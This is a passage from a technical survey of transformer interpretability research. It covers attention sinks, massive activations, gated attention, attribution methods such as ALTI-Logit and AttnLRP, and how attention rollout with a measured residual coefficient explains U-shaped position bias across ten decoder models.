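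The start token can also distort averages over positions. Its mixing ratio is zero, as for any first token in a decoder. Suppose a text has ten tokens, the start token's residual vector has a length of 1,000, and the other nine positions look like the example. Averaging the ten ratios gives 10.8% instead of 12%, a small error. Dividing the sum of the context lengths by the sum of all the lengths gives 0.6%, because the start token makes up most of the denominator. The average length of the residual vectors would be about 105, although nine of the ten have a length of 5. In Llama 2 7B, such an average would jump at layer 2 and drop sharply near the end, even if the ordinary tokens changed smoothly. Leaving out sink positions or reporting a median is safer.

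Some attention sinks occur after the first token. Sun and colleagues' 2024 measurements show massive activations in Llama 2 7B at the first token and also at the first period or line break. This probably explains the cluster that Ferrando and Voita found in the same model, where the first period of a text takes in almost no context in most layers. The period can attend to earlier words, but its residual vector is hundreds of times longer than an ordinary context vector, so adding the context changes it very little.

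In models with learned value offsets, how much a measure discounts a sink also depends on how it handles those offsets. A sink's value vector can be short because the part computed from the token cancels the offset. A measure that divides each head's offset among the tokens by attention weight, as Ferrando and colleagues do for GPT-2, counts the sink as a short vector. A measure that sets the offset aside, as Oh and Schuler's does, keeps only the part computed from the token, which can be as long as the offset. The problem doesn't arise in Llama, which has no such offsets.

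### BERT's separator token compared

Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] in BERT also has large attention weights and short vectors. Using vector norms corrects the measure for [SEP] in the same way as for the first token.

Unlike a decoder's first token, however, [SEP] can attend to the whole text, so its vector changes with the input and its own mixing ratio isn't fixed at zero. BERT's post-norm layers also prevent any position from passing a vector hundreds of times longer than the rest to the next layer. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by training a small decoder with BERT's arrangement of normalization. It still formed sinks, in 13.5% of heads compared with 18.2% in the pre-norm version, but the massive activations appeared only before each normalization, not in the stream that later layers receive. A single very long vector therefore distorts averages mainly in pre-norm decoders.

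### The start token in Llama 3's heatmaps

Arras and colleagues published heatmaps for the five sentences in which Llama-3.2-1B most strongly preferred the correct verb form. In all five, the subject is the last token before the verb. ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both the subject and the start token, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the subject. The start token is the same in every sentence, so it carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

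ALTI-Logit's score for the start token (position 1) has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{start}} = \sum_l \Delta^l_{\leftarrow 1} + \sum_l \sum_{j>1} \Delta^l_{\leftarrow j}\, m^{l-1}_{j,1}.$$

The start token's relevance has two parts. The first is what attention to the start position adds directly to the difference between the two verb forms, and it could be a real contribution. The second is the start token's estimated share of what all the other positions add, and it is more likely an artifact.

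The second part is positive whenever the other positions favor the predicted verb and the start token already has a share in them. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so 15 layers of mixing come before the last one. With the 32% share from the example, if attention to the other positions adds 4 logits in the last layer, the start token is credited with 1.3 of them, even if the heads used only the subject's grammatical number. AttnLRP doesn't use these shares.

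There is also evidence that sink tokens make a real, constant contribution to attention outputs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier finding that this contribution is nearly identical at every position, like a learned offset. In 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with fixed values at the layer where they first appear. Average values left accuracy on five tests at 68.9%, while zeros reduced it to 36.8% and made the model useless at predicting text. The model therefore needs these activations, and they act as constants.

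They may be needed only to attract attention, though. Without them, attention would shift to ordinary words and bring in unwanted content, which could cause the same collapse. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which each head had an extra key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the prediction loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 in the ordinary model. A sink that contributes nothing is evidently enough for a model trained with one. A model without this option may still have learned to use its start token's small constant vector.

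The two explanations predict different signs for the start token's score, because each score measures the predicted verb form's lead over the other form. If the start token always adds 0.5 logits to "are" relative to "is", its direct part will be +0.5 before plural verbs and −0.5 before singular ones. But the estimated share should tend to be positive in both cases. Arras and colleagues' benchmark contains thousands of sentences of each kind, so researchers could check this without a new method.

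For now, most of the start token's relevance seems more likely to be an artifact, because small shares accumulate across layers even if the token adds nothing to the choice of verb. AttnLRP's heatmaps don't prove this, because AttnLRP also passes relevance through the attention scores, so a small total for the start token could contain positive and negative parts that cancel. LRP with frozen attention weights would allow a cleaner comparison.

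The start token may also explain much of why ALTI-Logit scores lower than AttnLRP on Llama 3. In Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit ranks the subject first or second in 69% of sentences. If the ranking left out the start token, the subject could come first in up to 69% of sentences, compared with the 67–74% implied by AttnLRP's published scores.

Removing the start token from the input is a riskier test because it can make the model perform much worse, depending on how the model was trained. Any change in the relevance scores could then reflect the worse performance. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had a start token in first position, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained with start tokens between documents and attention limited to a single document, the loss rose only from 2.67 to 2.68.

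### Models with few or no sinks

A model doesn't need a sink if its attention weights don't have to add up to 1. Gu and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with ordinary attention and one that computes each weight separately with a sigmoid function, which returns a value between 0 and 1. The share of sink heads was 45% in the ordinary model and 2.5% in the sigmoid model, which also had no massive activations. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

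Another solution is to let a head reduce its output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate after the weighted sum in each head. The gate multiplies every coordinate of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. They tested several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token.

| Model | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
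|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Gate on each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The last row shows that a sink can exist without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues say that the gate in that row does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their figures this attention falls by about a third. The gates in the second row average only 0.116, so most of the attention output never reaches the residual stream.

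A gate doesn't always remove the sink. A later comparison, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found that gating halved the largest activations, but attention to the first token changed no more than it did between training runs. Attention residuals, the design used in Kimi K3, reduced the largest activations by 60% without lowering attention to the first token. The gated model also relied more on the end of its context, so less attention to the first token did not lead to more even use of the text.

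Adding the gate to the token-by-token split is simple. If $v^h_j$ is token *j*'s value vector in head *h* and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, the transformed vector becomes

$$T_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\,\big(v^h_j \odot g^h_i\big)\,W^h_O, \qquad g^h_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W^h_\theta\big).$$

The gate depends on the vector at the attending position *i*, so all the tokens that a head attends to from there share the same gate. With the gate frozen, the parts still add up exactly to the attention output, but this ignores how earlier words influenced the gate, as it does for the gates in Llama's feed-forward networks. A gate with a single number per head leaves the balance between tokens within that head unchanged but makes their parts shorter relative to the residual vector. A gate with one number per coordinate can also change the balance between tokens. If the gate acts on the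 value vectors, $g^h_j$ replaces $g^h_i$, because the model computes the gate from the token that supplies the information.

A measure that leaves out the gate will overstate mixing even if the model has no sink. Suppose the head in the earlier example now gives a weight of only 0.1 to the start token and 0.45 to each of the other two, and a gate multiplies its output by 0.1. Going by the attention weights alone, 55% of the result comes from context, most of that from a real word. With the gate and the residual connection included, the mixing ratio is 4.9%. Raw attention maps from gated models may therefore look more informative without being any more reliable as a measure of mixing.

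## How position shapes influence in models of 3 to 176 billion parameters

Rollout estimates how much each input token influences a later vector, but it greatly overestimates the influence of early tokens, mostly because it overstates what attention adds in each layer. Across ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using a measured share for attention in every layer reduced the error by about 85%. Like the models' gradients, the corrected rollout usually gives more influence to the start and end of a text than to the middle. These results are averages over many texts, so they do not show that rollout identifies the right words in a particular text.

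### Why attention alone collapses onto the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied rollout in a decoder with attention but no residual connections. They proved that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100% at every position, whatever the text.

The proof relies on softmax, which never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues assume that the query and key matrices are bounded and that repeated multiplication by the value matrices doesn't make vectors grow without limit. Every permitted attention weight then stays above some minimum $\varepsilon$. Under the causal mask, information from token *j* can exist only at position *j* and later. In each layer, every one of those positions gives at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of its attention to the tokens before *j*, and that part of the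 result contains nothing from token *j*. After $t+1$ layers, token *j*'s share at position *i* is therefore at most

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t,$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. The first token loses nothing, because its position can attend only to itself. If every weight is at least 1%, the eleventh token loses at least a tenth of its share in each layer and keeps no more than about 4% after 31 layers.

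Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it. Some models penalize distance with ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount *m*, called the slope, for each position of distance. Each head has a different slope. In a single layer, this always favors recent tokens. Over many layers, distant tokens gain influence because they have more routes to the final position, an effect Jin and colleagues described in ordinary rollout. Wu and colleagues show that with one slope and *L* layers, influence peaks at a distance of roughly $L/(e^m-1)$. With 30 layers, the peak is about 24 tokens back for a slope of 0.8 and about 285 tokens back for a slope of 0.1.

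### Adding the residual connection

Trained decoders show no such collapse. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by the residual connection. They describe each layer as a weighted average of leaving every vector where it is and mixing the vectors through attention:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda A.$$

A coefficient $\lambda$ of 1 gives Wu and colleagues' model, and 1/2 gives Abnar and Zuidema's rollout. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it separately in each layer. In the first version of their paper, they compared the length of the attention output $a$ with that of the residual stream $x$ it joins, taking each norm over all the tokens in the text:

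$$\lambda = \frac{\|a\|}{\|x\| + \|a\|}.$$

Three tokens and two layers are enough to see the effect. If every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can access, then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the residual connection, the last row of $A^2$ gives the last token's sources as 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for positions one to three. With a coefficient of 0.2 in both layers, the product is

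$$R^2 = 0.64\,I + 0.32\,A + 0.04\,A^2.$$

The three terms correspond to skipping attention twice, passing through it once and passing through it twice. The three positions now contribute 0.13, 0.12 and 0.75 to the last token, so the middle one contributes least, though only slightly less than the first.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, in a model with a limited number of layers, each further layer either moves influence toward the start of the text or leaves it unchanged. They also prove that smaller coefficients move influence toward the end, as do position encodings that favor recent tokens, such as ALiBi. The proofs assume that a later position never gives a larger share of its attention to any opening stretch of the text than an earlier position does. The averaged attention patterns in the models they tested very nearly met this condition.

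These opposing forces do not always produce a U-shape. In a three-token counterexample from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the third position puts 98% of its attention on the second, and the second puts 99% on itself. With enough mixing, the first token supplies 2% of the last vector, the second 84% and the third 14%. Huan and Yuan (2026) also conclude, in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, that neither the causal mask nor the residual connection alone forces a U-shape.

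### When a deep model still collapses

A residual connection only delays the collapse if the coefficient stays the same in every layer. In the three-token example, a coefficient of 0.2 repeated over 30 layers gives the first token 93% of the last vector and leaves the last token with 1%. What matters is the sum of the coefficients. Under conditions similar to Wu and colleagues', Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that

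$$P_{ij} \le \exp\Big(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_{s=1}^{T}\lambda_s\Big) \qquad (j>1),$$

where *T* is the number of layers. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, every token but the first loses its share. If the sum stays finite, each position keeps some of its own token no matter how many layers follow.

If the coefficient starts at 0.2 and halves in each layer, its sum over all layers is 0.4, and the last token in the example keeps 76% of its vector no matter how many layers follow. If the coefficient is instead 0.2 divided by the layer number, the sum grows without limit and the first token eventually dominates. A falling coefficient therefore does not always prevent collapse. If the residual stream grew as the square root of depth, as expected from random updates of equal length, the coefficient would shrink only as one over the square root of depth, which is too slow to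 prevent collapse.

No real model has infinitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that the coefficients they measured would have a finite sum if a model had infinitely many layers.

### The shape before training

Because these coefficients come from trained models, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, considers it partly circular to use them as evidence that the architecture causes the bias. Chowdhury starts from an untrained network, in which attention is nearly uniform because queries and keys are still unrelated. Given a constant coefficient, the influence of each position then has an exact formula. For two layers with a coefficient of 0.2 and a very long text, 64% of the influence stays at the last position, and the density elsewhere is

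$$\rho(x) = 0.32 + 0.04\,\ln\frac{1}{x},$$

where *x* is the position as a fraction of the text's length. The density is 0.50 one percent of the way into the text, 0.35 halfway through and 0.32 just before the end. More layers make the rise toward the start steeper.

To test the theory, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how sensitive its last vector was to each of 2,048 input positions. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE, Qwen2's position encoding, made almost no difference. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and rotating random vectors doesn't change how they match on average. After training, the profile kept its broad shape but gained sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

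On the right side of this U-shape, influence keeps falling until the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last one. Herasimchyk and colleagues confirm that uniform attention gives a recency peak only one token wide, so the wider peaks in trained models must have an additional cause, such as attention that favors recent words. Uniform attention can also give the first token a strong cumulative influence without producing an attention sink, which is a large attention weight within a head. Chowdhury nevertheless calls the rise at the start the true origin of attention sinks.

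### Comparison with trained models

The first version of Herasimchyk and colleagues' paper covered one Falcon model, two MPT models and two BLOOM models, all of which use ALiBi. The coefficient fell with depth in most of them. To build the attention matrices, the researchers kept the causal mask and the distance penalties but set to zero the part of each attention score that depends on the words. The rollout therefore depended on the text only through the measured coefficient.

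Gradient influence measures how sensitive the probability of the predicted token is to small changes in each input embedding. On educational web text, its rank correlation with the context-mixing measure across positions was 0.91 for BLOOM-176B and 0.88 for MPT-7B, compared with −0.57 and −0.43 when the measure left out the residual connection. The correlation was weaker for Falcon (0.60) and MPT-30B (0.62). The correlations without the residual connection are negative because attention alone ranks recent tokens last, while the models depend on them heavily.

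The revised version adds five models with RoPE and a new coefficient:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|a\| + \|x+a\| - \|x\|}{2\,\|x+a\|}.$$

The formula estimates attention's contribution by averaging the length of the attention output and the amount that output adds to the stream's length, as in a Shapley value. Unlike the old coefficient, it depends on the output's direction relative to the stream. For a stream of length 10 and an attention output of length 3, the old coefficient is always 23%. The new one is 23% if the two point the same way, 16% if they are perpendicular and zero if they are opposite.

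The table shows the distance between each rollout's profile and the measured one, computed on 1,000 texts of 256 tokens per model. The distance is the average fraction of the text's length that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. The last column replaces gradients with blank-out, which sets one embedding to zero at a time and measures the change in the predicted token's logit.

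| Model | Layers | No residual | Fixed half | Old coefficient | New coefficient | New coefficient, blank-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| MPT-30B | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| BLOOM-176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
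| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A distance of 0.60 means that influence is misplaced by an average of 153 positions in a text of 256 tokens. At 0.11, the error is about 28 positions. Across all ten models and three collections of text, the mean distance was 0.60 with the fixed half, hardly better than the 0.62 without the residual, and 0.09 with the new coefficient.

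The old coefficient works reasonably well with ALiBi but poorly with RoPE, and in Qwen2.5 its error grows with the number of layers. It probably overstates mixing, because it is at least as large as the new coefficient whenever the residual stream has a larger norm than the attention output, and a small excess in each layer adds up over 80 layers. Yet the old coefficient does better in three of the five ALiBi models. Neither formula has a free parameter, but the choice between them makes a large difference, so testing models outside these ten would make the result more convincing.

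### How far the match can be trusted

Gradients are an imperfect standard because they describe only very small changes to the input. The blank-out results largely address this limitation. The new rollout differs from the blank-out profile by 0.10 on average, and the gradient and blank-out profiles differ by 0.06, so part of the remaining error may come from the measurements. Blank-out also has a weakness, since zero embeddings do not occur when these models process ordinary text.

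As a stronger check, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models and used measurements made beforehand to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. When attention outputs in Qwen3-8B were multiplied by 0.8, the rollout predicted that the last 26 positions would gain 7.0 percentage points of influence, but the measured gain was 2.3. In Falcon, the predicted gain was 6.0 points and the measured gain was 0.2.

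Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the shortfall to later layers, which respond to the change, while the rollout keeps its attention matrices fixed. Ablations of single heads have the same problem. The coefficient therefore seems to identify the right force, but it can't predict how much a model's behavior will change.

The rollout also uses different information for the two groups of models. For those with ALiBi, it ignores the content of the text and the directions and lengths of the value vectors. This makes the close match more surprising and suggests that the average profile depends little on individual words. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) as evidence that position bias persists even when the words are scrambled.

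The same simplification is impossible with RoPE, because removing the content of the queries and keys would also remove the information about position. The RoPE rollouts instead score each token's transformed vector by its distance from the attention output, much as ALTI does, and average the scores over the texts. They include the value and output matrices but depend more on what the model learned, so their success is weaker evidence that the architecture alone produces the profile.

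Neither kind of rollout includes the feed-forward networks, which can strengthen or weaken what attention brought in. Both also lack a separate term for layer normalization, which may affect how a token's position shapes its influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a simplified model by Kim and colleagues in which layer normalization makes attention in the second layer favor recent tokens, but argue that their own close match with ALiBi models makes a separate term unnecessary for predicting the average profile.

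A less visible weakness is that each coefficient uses norms over all the tokens in a text. If the first token has a very long residual vector, it can distort these norms, as it distorts averages over positions, and make the coefficient far too low for ordinary tokens. The measured influence concerns only the prediction at the last position, so computing the coefficient at that position alone would show whether the good match depends on this distortion.

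Text length matters as well. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, the new coefficient still came closest in every model, with distances of 0.04 to 0.16. But in three of the ALiBi models, the fixed half was nearly as good:

| Model | Fixed half | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.15 | 0.14 |

These are among the shallowest models in the set. In the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B, the distances were 0.66 and 0.12.

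Jin and colleagues found almost no relation between a word's position and the effect of replacing it in models that included Qwen3, which seems to conflict with a U-shaped profile. The difference may come from the tasks, since the answer to a question about a paragraph can depend on a word anywhere in it, while the next token in ordinary web text usually depends on the last few words. In both studies, rollout with a fixed half overstates the influence of early tokens.

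A U-shaped profile does not necessarily make a model worse at using the middle of its prompt. That weakness, known as "lost in the middle", is a drop in how often a model answers correctly when the relevant text is in the middle, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its connection to the profile for future work. Training data may also contribute. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with small attention networks, the pattern appeared only when the answers in the training data were always at the start or the end. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4, perform almost equally well wherever the relevant text is, so an architectural tendency need not determine performance.

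### Why the coefficient is not BERT's mixing ratio

The coefficient for a decoder covers everything attention adds, including a token's attention to itself, which the mixing ratio counts as part of the token's own contribution. A coefficient of 0.19 would therefore not mean the same amount of context as BERT-base's mean mixing ratio of 19%.

In the earlier example with a residual vector of length 10, attention to the token itself added a vector of length 1 and attention to the context added one of length 3. If all three vectors point the same way, the mixing ratio is 3/14, or 21%, while both versions of the coefficient give 4/14, or 29%. The coefficient is higher because it counts the whole attention output, and only three-quarters of that output comes from other tokens. Multiplying 4/14 by three-quarters gives the mixing ratio. Rollout makes this correction through the diagonal of its attention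 matrix, but a plot of the coefficient alone leaves it out.

The mixing ratio and the new coefficient also differ in how they average over tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated a ratio for every token and then took the mean, so a very long vector counted no more than any other. The coefficient combines all the vectors in a text before dividing. When the context part points against the token's own vector, the coefficient falls but the mixing ratio stays the same. To compare a decoder with BERT, researchers would need to compute the mixing ratio for each token on similar texts.

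### Depth and scale

A larger model usually has more layers, which would bring it closer to collapse if each layer mixed as much as in a smaller model. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that larger models don't move closer to collapse. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the number of layers rises from 28 to 80, but the distance between the new rollout and gradient influence stays between 0.11 and 0.12, and the measured profile does not collapse onto the first token. However, the fit to blank-out is worst in the two largest models, BLOOM-176B and Qwen2.5-72B.

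One possible reason is that each layer of a deeper model changes the vectors less. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. If it also spreads the mixing over more layers, each coefficient would be smaller, but their sum could stay about the same. They used only one pair of models in this experiment and did not measure mixing between tokens.

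Their measurements of attention outputs suggest the same for Llama. If *q* is the length of an attention output divided by the length of the residual stream it is added to, the old coefficient is $q/(1+q)$, apart from differences in how the two studies average over tokens. In the 8B, 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 models, *q* drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers, so the coefficient should too.

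Csordás and colleagues found a related result by skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model at earlier positions hardly changed later predictions, except for some layers at the very top. The same layers mattered a great deal for the prediction at their own position. Late layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction, rather than simply mix less context, and to add little that later positions use.

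The pattern is weaker in the Qwen 3 models, where the contributions of later layers decline less, especially in the 14B version. Qwen 3 32B reverses it, with early layers contributing less than late ones. It seems to start combining information across positions only at around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of the information from earlier tokens. Most of these measurements come from ten school mathematics problems, so other kinds of text might give different results.
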